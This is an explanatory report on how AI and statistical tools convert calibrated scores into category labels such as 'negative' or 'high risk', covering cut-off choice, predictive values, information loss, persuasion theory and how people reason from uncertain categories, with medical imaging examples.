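# Category Labels on Model Outputs and the Decisions Made from Them

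## What a model computes and what it reports

A category label is a word or class, such as "abnormal", "high risk" or "pass", that software reports in place of the number its model computed. Programs that read X-rays mark findings as positive or negative, risk tools in bail courts sort defendants into levels, and language models grade the answers of other language models as acceptable or not. The underlying model usually computes a score on a scale, which is converted to a label before anyone acts on it. Researchers in medicine, statistics, psychology and computer science have studied how this conversion affects people's decisions.

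In an invented case, a woman with a cough has a chest X-ray at an emergency department. A model checks the image for a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The model computes 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctor's screen shows "negative", and the woman goes home.

### From score to action

The 0.30 is a score, the graded number a model computes for a case before anyone attaches a category label. Real products compute similar scores. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied hChestXR, a commercial program in routine use at a Turkish emergency department. It computes a separate score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings. Lunit INSIGHT CXR scores ten findings from 0 to 100. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes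 its output as a "probability or abnormality score", but a probability and an abnormality score are different things.

A probability estimate is a score that people are supposed to read as the chance that something is true, here that the woman has a nodule. A raw score of 0.30 may not mean a 30% chance. In an example from *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a vet can read a program's output of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a dog has lymphoma only after someone has calibrated the program. A program is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. If the chest program is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.30 have a nodule.

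A model can rank patients well and still underestimate their risk overall. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 894 women to evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour were compared at random, ADNEX had given the higher estimate to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. But the number of malignancies was 23% higher than the sum of the estimates.

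The usual repair is to fit a small correction on cases with known outcomes. It works on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and in its common form is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the data determine a and b. For ADNEX, holding b at 1, Van Calster and colleagues found a = 0.81. An estimate of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.81 gives −0.04, which is a probability of 0.49. So a "30%" from this model, in this hospital population, was on average closer to a coin flip. The correction leaves the order of the patients alone (as long as b is positive) and changes only the numbers. For the woman with the cough, assume that someone has already done this work and that her 0.30 really does mean 30%.

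Next the software applies a cut-off, or threshold, which is the score at which the reported word changes. hChestXR reports any score above 50 as positive and any other score as negative, so a score of 30 is "negative". The manufacturer chose that cut-off and the hospital didn't change it. Doctors using ADNEX often apply a cut-off of 10% when choosing between more and less extensive surgery, so a woman with an estimate of 30% is "high risk". Where a cut-off should be set depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

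The cut-off can vary from place to place even for a single product. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening for tuberculosis*, a report on a screening programme in Nigeria, describes software called qXR with a default cut-off of 0.50, which some other programmes have lowered to 0.30. It cites figures from Nigeria's rural northeast, where the software correctly cleared 62.8% of people without tuberculosis at 0.50 but only 29.8% at 0.30, and the number of laboratory tests rose from 435 to 738 at the lower cut-off. Someone without symptoms who scores 0.40 is sent for a test if the cut-off is 0.30 and sent home if it is 0.50. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* evaluates a Chinese tuberculosis product with a cut-off of 0.35.

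The scores can also shift while the cut-off stays the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a regional breast screening programme in the UK that tried a vendor's preset cut-off, which would have recalled 48.3% of women for further checks. Local calibration lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. The programme needed a separate cut-off for each software version.

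Once the score falls on one side of the cut-off, the software assigns a category label, such as "negative", "low risk", "normal" or "no findings". A designer chooses this wording; the arithmetic does not determine it. The software then displays the label or passes it on, with or without the score. hChestXR draws a box around each positive finding and shows the score beside it. Scores of 50 or below were not accessible even to Damar and Yaman, so they could not check the program's calibration or try a different cut-off. They describe a 25-year-old man whose collapsed lung the program flagged at 91 out of 100, and a 58-year-old man with a partly collapsed lung that it did not flag. They could report only that the second man's score was 50 or less, so it could have been 49 or 2. The invented woman's score of 30 would also have been inaccessible.

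The last is the downstream decision maker, the person or program that acts on an output without having produced it. Here that is the doctor, but it could also be a program that moves "negative" scans to the bottom of the queue. The doctor may have other evidence, such as the woman's history of smoking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and experimenters have looked for it in radiologists. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act mentions this bias by name and requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it.

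An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or classifies other outputs, for instance by scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to every possible grade (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*). This set of probabilities is the judgment distribution. Most systems keep the grade with the highest probability, or draw one at random from the distribution, and discard the probabilities. The single class or grade that remains is a hard verdict. If a judge puts 0.70 on "pass" and 0.30 on "fail", and the system keeps the more probable grade, the next program receives only "pass".

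### What "negative" is worth

Four standard rates, which are easy to mix up, help show how much a doctor should trust the label. The table covers 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have a nodule. Its error rates are close to those that Damar and Yaman measured for nodules and masses, where the program found 62 of the 98 cases and raised 11 false alarms among the other 822 patients.

| | Nodule | No nodule | Total | Rate |
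|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 63 | 12 | 75 | Positive predictive value: 63/75 = 84% |
| Labelled negative | 37 | 888 | 925 | False omission rate: 37/925 = 4% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| Rate | Sensitivity: 63/100 = 63% | Specificity: 888/900 = 99% | | |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software labels positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels negative. Positive predictive value is the share of positive labels that are correct in a given population, and the false discovery rate is the share that are wrong, which is 16% here. The false omission rate is the share of negative labels that are wrong.

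Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true outcome, which the doctor does not yet know. The doctor has the label, so the rates to ask for are those in the right-hand column, which are conditional on the label. The program in the table misses more than a third of nodules, but only 4% of its negatives are wrong because most patients have no nodule.

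The right-hand column also changes with the population. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, read the X-rays of people among whom only 1 in 100 had a nodule, its positive predictive value would fall from 84% to about 32%, and its false omission rate would drop to 0.4%. Damar and Yaman caution that this applies to their own figures. Every patient in their study had also had a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray imaging, so disease was more common among them than in an ordinary emergency department.

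The table also doesn't show the model's estimate for an individual patient. The 4% is an average over everyone with a negative label, including people who scored 0.01. A doctor who sees "negative" and knows the table will put the woman's chance of a nodule at 4%, although the model estimated it at 30%.

### Four kinds of report

The woman's 0.30 could have reached the doctor as any of four statements, and each would need a different kind of check.

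A "30% chance of a nodule" is an estimate that no single patient's result can prove wrong. To check it, someone has to collect many patients with the same estimate and count how many have a nodule.

Strictly, the classification "negative" means that the score fell below the cut-off, so it is accurate even if a patient has a nodule. "No nodule" is a factual claim about the patient's lung, and it is false if a nodule is there. Software that reported "no nodule" whenever the calibrated probability of a nodule was 0.30 would be wrong three times in ten.

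"No follow-up needed" is a recommendation, an output that names an action rather than a state of the world. Whether it is good advice depends not only on the patient's lung but also on how harmful a missed nodule would be, what a second scan costs, and whether she can easily come back. It could be reasonable at a 30% probability of a nodule if the patient is too frail for any treatment, yet bad advice for someone else at 5%.

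The products do not always support reading "negative" as "no nodule", though the inference is easy to make. Lunit's program is "not designed to detect normal chest radiographs", according to *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*. To find normal X-rays with it, the researchers had to create a measure, 100 minus the highest of the ten abnormality scores, and choose a cut-off. hChestXR does have a "No Findings" output, but it covers only the program's eight targets, so an image showing some other abnormality can still get that output.

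In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the statistician Frank Harrell argues that assigning a class is in effect already making a decision, on the assumption that every user weighs the consequences the same way. For example, Harrell would like the weather service to give a probability of rain, so as to personally weigh the small nuisance of carrying an umbrella against the chance of getting wet. A probability also gives the error rate of the decision. If the chance of disease is 10% and the doctor does not treat, the chance that this is a mistake is 10%.

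Some newer systems write sentences instead of showing a label. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company Aidoc a "breakthrough device" designation for a feature that reads chest X-rays and drafts report text (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared five models that write whole reports. To score the reports finding by finding, they used another program to convert the text into labels marking each finding as present or absent.

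People also leave out uncertainty. The radiologists' reports in that study had a median length of five words, which leaves little room for a probability. When Damar and Yaman needed a true answer for each patient, they took it from radiologists' CT reports, counting "probable", "suspicious" and "possible" findings all as positive and not keeping the hedges as separate data.

Regulators draw these distinctions differently. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) separates software that supports a clinician with recommendations from software that issues a specific output or directive, and the first kind can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets further conditions. The guidance uses "recommendation" more broadly than this report does. Its examples of software with a single recommendation include a program that predicts the risk of heart disease, which this report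 would call an estimate, and one that names an antibiotic, which this report would also call a recommendation. Rewording the chest program's output would not exempt it, because software that analyses medical images remains a device whichever of the four statements it produces.

### Changed decisions and worse decisions

Replacing the estimate with a category may change what people decide, and the new decisions may be worse. A fairly simple experiment can settle whether decisions change. Researchers could show the same X-rays to two groups of doctors, give one group "30%" and the other "negative", and count how many in each group order a follow-up scan.

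A difference in that count does not answer the second question. Perhaps the doctors who saw "30%" ordered far too many scans and the label led to better decisions. An experimenter needs a standard to call a decision worse, and whether the patient turned out to have a nodule is a poor one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, also use the example of an umbrella. Someone who takes one because of a good forecast of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman et al. propose comparing each choice with the best response to the information the person had, under a scoring rule that the person knew.

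This standard has an awkward result for the woman with the cough, because the right decision depends on whether the doctor has the estimate or only the label. Suppose an unnecessary follow-up scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed nodule does 9. The estimate puts the chance of a nodule at 30%, so sending her home has an expected harm of 0.30 × 9 = 2.7, ordering the scan has an expected harm of 0.70 × 1 = 0.7, and the doctor should order the scan. If the doctor has only the word "negative" and the table, the chance of a nodule is 4%. The expected harm is then 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 for sending her home and 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 for the scan, so the doctor should send her home.

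So a doctor who sends the patient home may have reasoned well from the label. The decision is still worse than the one the estimate would have supported, because the software replaced the number with a word. A doctor who takes "negative" to mean "certainly no nodule", and ignores other signs of one, makes a further mistake. Researchers need an experiment that can distinguish these two problems before they can attribute a bad decision to the label or the reader.

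Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of people making decisions with AI help. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in the participants' decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a best response to exist.

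## What a cut-off discards, and when nothing is lost

At a probability of 30%, a scan was the better choice for the woman with the cough. Below some lower probability, a scan is no longer worthwhile. That threshold depends only on how bad an unnecessary scan would be and how bad a missed nodule would be.

### The best cut-off for one decision

Let p be the calibrated probability of a nodule, C the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Ordering the scan is a mistake only if the patient has no nodule, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Sending her home is a mistake only if she has one, so its expected cost is p × M. The scan is the better choice when

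(1 − p) × C < p × M

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (C + M)

For a doctor with the earlier values, C = 1 and M = 9, the best cut-off is 0.10. If the supplier of the chest program has set it at 0.50, the program labels the woman's 0.30 "negative", and a doctor who follows the label accepts an expected loss of 2.7 instead of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.50 is right only for a doctor who considers a missed nodule exactly as bad as an unnecessary scan.

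The formula also implies that a cut-off of t suits someone who considers a miss (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, lowered its risk threshold for urgent cancer referrals from 5% to 3%, according to *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025). If those percentages are individual patients' probabilities, the implied harm of a missed cancer rose from 19 to about 32 times that of an unnecessary referral.

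Flores, Schiff and colleagues give the general form of the result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). They also show that judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, amounts to setting C equal to M. In criminal sentencing, that means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

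Realistic estimates of harm can move the cut-off far from 0.50. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. It measures each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a cancer that doctors miss, 15 for one they find and treat, and 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. Since treatment doesn't save everyone, M is the difference between the two cancer figures, which is 80. The cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, whereas the cut-off that produces the fewest wrong labels in their data is 31%. A woman with an estimated risk of 30% is "high risk" at the first cut-off and "low risk" at the second. Moving from 6% to 31% lowers sensitivity from 98% to 88% and raises specificity from 61% to 85%.

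Another popular method picks the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method implicitly weighs missed cases against false alarms according to how common the disease is. If 25% of people have the disease, one missed case counts as much as three false alarms. If 75% have it, one false alarm counts as much as three missed cases. With calibrated probabilities, the method puts the cut-off at the prevalence, the share of the population with the disease. Lung cancer is more common in men, so the method would treat a missed case as less serious in a man than in a woman, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist doing the same.

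*Triage with AI*, a 2025 preprint, applied an open-source model to 114,229 screening mammograms and estimated what would happen if radiologists never looked at those with scores below a cut-off. The Youden cut-off of 0.20 would remove 75% of the caseload and miss 121 additional cancers, while a cut-off of 0.05 would remove 36% and miss no additional cancers. Both estimates generously assume that radiologists would find 30% more of the cancers in the mammograms they still read. The preprint calls 0.20 "mathematically optimal", but by Smits's argument it is optimal only for a clinic that weighs missed cancers against unnecessary readings the way the Youden index does.

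The best cut-off in a finite set of cases can differ from the one the formula gives. *Label leakage unmasked*, a study of autism screening models, searched for the best cut-off under several weightings of misses against false alarms. It was 0.48 when both errors counted equally, and 0.34, 0.14 and 0.02 when a miss counted two, five and ten times as much as a false alarm. The formula gives 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09. The gap between 0.02 and 0.09 matters little here, because cut-offs of 0.14 and 0.02 produced almost the same labels, with sensitivities of 99.8% and 100%.

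### The same word in another population

As with the chest program, a positive label is less often correct when the disease is rarer, and the difference can change what a doctor should do. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The program labels 90 of those 100 positive, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so a positive label is correct 50% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, it labels 9 of them positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy patients. A positive label is then correct 9 times in 108, or about 8% of the time.

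For the doctor whose best cut-off is a 10% chance of disease, a "positive" label is a good reason to order a scan in a population where 10% have the disease. At 1% prevalence, the same label from the same program leaves the patient's chance of disease below the cut-off, so the doctor should not order the scan on that evidence alone.

Patients with the same label can also have different risks. Nicholson and colleagues give the example of CA125, a protein in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect ovarian cancer. A result of 35 units per millilitre or more is labelled "abnormal", and 9% of women with an abnormal result have the disease. But a woman whose result is exactly 35 has a risk of only 1%, well below NICE's 3% threshold, although the average for the label is above it. Risk also depends on age. A result of 38 means a risk of 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70,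 so only the older woman reaches the threshold.

### Moving the line in breast screening

Some programs use three labels, which leaves the user to decide what the middle one means. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested Transpara, a commercial program that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk, in a study published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2025. They ran it on old screening exams and checked a state registry for cancers diagnosed within a year (Imaging Technology News, *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates*, 2025). The results below, for 26,693 digital mammograms, come from AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. The recall rate is the share of exams that would lead to further checks.

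| Who or what reads the exam | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 88.6% | 93.3% | 7.2% |
| AI, only "elevated" counts as positive | 74.4% | 86.3% | 14.0% |
| AI, "intermediate" also counts as positive | 94.0% | 58.6% | 41.8% |

The program's output is identical in the last two rows. If "intermediate" counts as negative, the program misses more cancers than the radiologists do. If it counts as positive, the program misses fewer but recalls nearly six times as many women. For one exam in the study, the radiologist saw nothing wrong, the program's rating was intermediate, and the woman had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. The program was right about her only if "intermediate" counts as negative.

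*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated category and another 7,365 in the intermediate one. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that the intermediate category held roughly 30 cancers. Recalling everyone in it would mean well over 200 false alarms for each additional cancer found. By the cut-off formula, that is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 200 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Someone with the underlying scores could instead recall only the women near the top of the category. These calculations apply to the AI reading alone, since the radiologists worked without it, and don't cover how such labels affect radiologists.

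The meaning of "elevated" also varies between studies. By the same arithmetic, about 3% of the elevated exams in Chen's study were cancers. The figure was 21.3% in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, which covers another screening programme. The label applied to 14% of exams in Chen's study and only 2.9% in the other, so it probably marked quite different levels of suspicion.

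The same label can also mean different things within one study. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* compares ordinary patients with women who had previously had breast surgery or who had a marker clip left in the breast after a biopsy. Among exams that the AI rated elevated, radiologists found 136 cancers per 1,000 in the ordinary patients, but about 49 per 1,000 in each of the other groups. Differences in prevalence explain little of this gap, because overall detection rates were similar. The AI rated exams elevated about twice as often in the other two groups, and most of the additional elevated ratings were false alarms.

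### What coarse categories cost

These examples each concern a particular cut-off. Forecasting tournaments provide a more general measure of the loss, because participants give thousands of numerical probabilities for events whose outcomes are later known.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with a failure from 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. But they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

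To measure how much such vagueness reduces accuracy, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, every forecast below 50% became 25%. They then compared Brier scores before and after this replacement. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

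| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Labels discard the most information when the underlying probabilities are good. The losses for superforecasters, the 2% of participants with the best results each year, look absurdly large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625. A few questions also pull up the average, but even the median loss for superforecasters was 142% when forecasts were rounded into two bins.

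The forecasters all gave numbers, so the study simulated vague language rather than testing people who used it. Rounding also helped slightly in one case. Moving ordinary forecasters' probabilities near 0% or 100% into the outermost of seven bins improved the median score by 0.5%, presumably because some of those forecasts were overconfident. A label might likewise do no harm to an overconfident model's output, although recalibrating the model would fix the problem more directly.

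Medical statisticians have long complained about the same practice in research, where researchers often split patients into two groups by blood pressure or age. Altman and Royston report in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006) that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. In one analysis of patients with a liver disease, a model that used the full measurement of blood bilirubin explained 31% more of the variation in outcomes than one that split it at the median. With Sauerbrei, they argue in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006) that searching the data for an "optimal" split also leads to serious bias.

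Losing statistical power matters to a researcher looking for a relationship, not to a doctor treating one patient, but a cut-off causes problems for both in the same way. It gives everyone in a group the same value and makes two people just either side of the line look very different. Much of the objection to labels is to having only two of them. Altman and Royston add that with four or five groups the loss can be quite small, which fits the forecasting results, where sorting into seven bins lost little for most people and sorting into two lost a lot.

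### When a label is enough

The case for labels begins with a theorem that seems to count against them. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is at least as informative as another, meaning that anyone who reasons correctly about probabilities can do at least as well with it, whatever the decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this holds exactly when the less informative signal can be generated from the other by adding randomness. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this test to compare people's probability judgements before and after practice with an AI.

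Economists call a category label a garbling of the score, meaning a less informative signal derived from it. This garbling needs no randomness, since anyone with the score and the cut-off can work out the label, but the score can't be recovered from the label. So a doctor who uses the information correctly can never gain by swapping the score for the label. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that garbling can reduce the expected benefit or leave it unchanged. For some decisions, using the label instead of the score leaves it unchanged.

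Of 1,000 invented patients with calibrated scores, 800 score 0.01, 100 score 0.30 and 100 score 0.80. These groups contain 8, 30 and 80 nodules respectively. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the total loss for two doctors who weigh a miss differently but both make the best possible use of what they receive.

| What the doctor receives | A miss costs 9 | A miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
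| The score | 162 | 58 |
| A label with a cut-off of 0.50 | 362 | 58 |
| A label with a cut-off of 0.10 | 162 | 98 |

For each doctor, one of the labels is exactly as good as the score. The doctor who assigns a loss of 9 to a miss scans patients who score 0.30 or 0.80 but not those who score 0.01, and the label with a cut-off of 0.10 separates patients the same way. Either doctor would incur a large extra loss by using the other's label.

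Economists who study persuasion have a general version of this result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse a sender who chooses what information a receiver gets before the receiver takes an action that affects them both. *Alea Iacta Est* (2018) credits the paper with showing that the sender loses nothing by sending only recommended actions.

The proof in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) merges messages that lead the receiver to the same action. For example, if scores of 0.30 and 0.80 both lead a doctor to order a scan, the sender can replace them with a single message and the doctor will still order the scan. Repeating this leaves one message per action, which can be a recommendation to take that action. The recommendations must also satisfy what *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) calls the obedience condition,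 which is that a receiver who gets a recommendation prefers following it to doing anything else.

If the program's designers know how the doctor weighs a missed case against an unnecessary scan, and the doctor has no evidence that the program lacks, "order a scan" is as useful for that decision as the score, and quicker to read. Wynants and colleagues, who mostly argue for continuous estimates, accept that risk groups tied to recommendations help in emergency medicine, where there is little time for deliberation. In *Classification vs. Prediction*, Harrell accepts labels for tasks such as recognising printed letters, where there is a single right answer and the probability of one letter is usually close to 1, so almost any cut-off in the middle of the range would give the same result.

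### Where the conditions fail

The designers of a medical product rarely know the costs. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard theory of persuasion takes the receiver's preferences as known. A supplier that sets one default cut-off for many hospitals knows much less about their preferences. According to Wynants and colleagues, reliable data on costs are seldom available and may not apply in another place or time. False alarms do more harm when waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it, and doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently. Expert bodies also disagree. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised them.

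Even within one hospital, the consequences of a wrong label depend on which test follows. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that a lower cut-off could make sense for a cheap and fairly harmless test, such as a chest X-ray, than for an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. A single "high risk" label therefore cannot have the right cut-off for both tests.

The second assumption, that the doctor knows nothing the program doesn't, is probably wrong in most consultations. In the standard model, which *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) sets out, the receiver starts from the same prior probabilities as the sender and learns only from the sender's message. But the doctor treating the woman with the cough also knows whether she smokes. Suppose smoking doubles the odds of a nodule, whatever the X-ray shows. A smoker with a score of 0.08 then has about a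 15% chance of a nodule and should have the scan, while a smoker with a score of 0.01 has about a 2% chance and should not. Yet both are labelled "negative" at a cut-off of 0.10, which is the right one for this doctor. Radiologists can also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which Transpara could not do in Chen's study.

The label must also fit the choices available. Harrell observes that when the probability is in the middle, the best decision is often to get more data. Suppose the doctor could also order a repeat X-ray in six weeks, with a loss of 0.2 if the patient has no nodule and 2 if she has one, because of the delay. The repeat X-ray is then the best choice for probabilities between about 3% and 29%, and the immediate scan is best above that. The doctor therefore needs two cut-offs, but a program with two labels has only one. The label also doesn't help when scans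 are scarce. If the program labels 75 patients positive and the hospital has 40 scanner appointments, someone has to choose among the 75 on other grounds.

"Without loss" in the theory of persuasion also refers to the sender's aims, which may differ from the receiver's. For example, a clinic that earns a fee for every scan and controls what the program reports about the 1,000 patients in the last table could recommend a scan for all of them. Since 118 of the 1,000 have a nodule, the average probability is 11.8%, above the doctor's cut-off of 10%. Scanning everyone costs 882 and scanning nobody costs 1,062, so a doctor with no other information does best to follow the recommendation. This satisfies the obedience condition, but the patients are much worse off than if the doctor had the scores, which would have reduced the cost to 162.

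Both bodies of theory assume a receiver who applies the rules of probability correctly. By Blackwell's theorem, a doctor who does this can do at least as well with 0.30 as with any label made from it. The theorem doesn't cover a doctor who misjudges what a 30% chance implies, and such a doctor might do better with a well-chosen "order a scan".

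## How people reason from a category that may be wrong

In 1994 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported that people who know a classification is uncertain often make predictions as if it were certain. They and others have since repeated the finding many times and looked for exceptions. None of the experiments in this section used an AI's output. The participants, many of them students, mostly read short stories or looked at simple shapes. They usually knew that the classification was uncertain, and often knew by how much, whereas a doctor who sees only "negative" isn't given the odds.

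In an invented case, a patient has a 65% chance of a viral infection and a 35% chance of a bacterial one. Of patients with the virus, 90% recover without antibiotics, but only 20% of those with the bacterium do. The correct prediction weights each recovery rate by the chance that it applies to this patient:

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.655

The patient therefore has a 65.5% chance of recovering without antibiotics. A doctor who decides that the infection is viral and reasons only from that would put the chance at 90%. This doctor would think the patient has a 10% chance of needing antibiotics, when the chance is really 34.5%. If antibiotics are worth prescribing when that chance is above 20%, the doctor would wrongly decide not to prescribe them.

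### Nurse, orderly or doctor

*Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and Murphy, 2013) describes a story used in an earlier experiment. Betty, a hospital patient with poor eyesight, sees a figure in white coming towards her room. She believes it is the nurse but realises it might be the orderly. Participants estimated how likely this person was to get Betty clean sheets, and how likely to answer a question about her medication. Other participants read a version in which the figure was probably the nurse but possibly Betty's doctor.

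An orderly is more likely than a doctor to bring sheets and less likely to answer a question about medication, so the two groups should have given different estimates. Under most conditions, once participants had decided the figure was a nurse, their estimates did not differ according to whether the other possibility was an orderly or a doctor. Yet other people had put the chance that the figure belonged to the less likely category at 25% to 50%.

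Comparing groups doesn't reveal how any one person reasoned, so later experiments used displays in which each person's answer indicates their reasoning. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, describe sets of shapes supposedly drawn by different children. In one set, Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares, all black. Participants hear about a new square and predict its pattern. Black is the better prediction because seven of the eleven squares are black. Participants who answer "striped" have considered only Federico, who probably drew the new square and whose squares are mostly striped.

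In an early experiment of this kind, only 30% of answers took both children into account, and 7 of 47 people consistently gave such answers. Some of those answers were probably miscounts. Murphy and colleagues tested this by changing the displays so that the second child's drawings no longer supported the "both children" answer. People still gave it 12% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary displays. Allowing for such errors, they estimate that about a quarter of answers really combine the categories. Zhu and Murphy estimate that about 25% of people combine them when the odds are roughly 65% to 35%.

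People often relied on one category even when two were equally likely. In one experiment, two children were equally likely to have drawn the new figure, and participants recognised this, rating the probability of their chosen child at 50.5% on average. They used both categories in only 48% of their answers, about the same as the 47% when one child was more likely. When one child's drawings were above the other's on the page, 14 of 16 people favoured the child at the top.

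Carelessness doesn't fully explain the results either. Murphy and colleagues asked 20 people to choose among written explanations for a prediction. They chose the correct explanation, which combined both children, only 35% of the time, and the one that used the likelier child alone 45% of the time. Many people apparently believe that using the likelier child alone is the right way to reason.

### Best guesses about causes and prices

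The error extends beyond categories. In 1973, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson described a version of it in problems where the answer to one uncertain question feeds into the next. People tended to treat their best guess at the first stage as true, which made their final estimates too confident.

*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) found the same pattern in reasoning about causes. In one problem, a lake has lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One species of snail could account for both losses, or two other species could account for one each. Most participants thought the single species was at least as likely as the pair, and on average they gave it a 66% chance and the pair 34%. They then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria.

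When the growth "usually" accompanied the more likely cause instead of "occasionally", the average estimate rose from 60% to 71%. When it usually accompanied the less likely cause, the estimate was 59%, practically unchanged. Participants had just given the less likely cause about a one in three chance, but they made their predictions as if it were impossible. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports the same error across eight studies, and *Belief digitization in economic prediction* (Johnson and Hill) extends the work to forecasts of asset prices.

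### When people consider the alternative

People find a frightening alternative harder to ignore. Zhu and Murphy gave 31 students stories such as one about Brian, who has a sore throat. His doctor is fairly sure it is a minor infection but mentions a small possibility of a cold in one version and of throat cancer in the other. The possibility of cancer should raise estimates of the chance that Brian will need surgery, and the possibility of a cold should raise estimates of the chance that he will have a fever.

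Across the stories, mentioning the dangerous alternative raised estimates of the matching outcome by 10.4 percentage points. Mentioning the harmless alternative raised estimates of its matching outcome by 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. For the woman with the cough, the less likely possibility is a nodule that could be cancer. A doctor who knows about that possibility may be less inclined to dismiss it than participants were to dismiss the orderly. Danger can also distort the classification. In a second experiment, the most likely category was the dangerous one. People used both categories, but some denied that the dangerous one was the most likely.

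Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, also found that people used several categories when the most likely one gave an ambiguous prediction, but that few did so when its prediction was clear. If Federico had drawn equal numbers of striped and black squares, for example, Cyrus's drawings would have broken the tie. A label with an obvious implication, such as "negative" for a patient waiting to go home, gives the reader no such reason to consider other categories.

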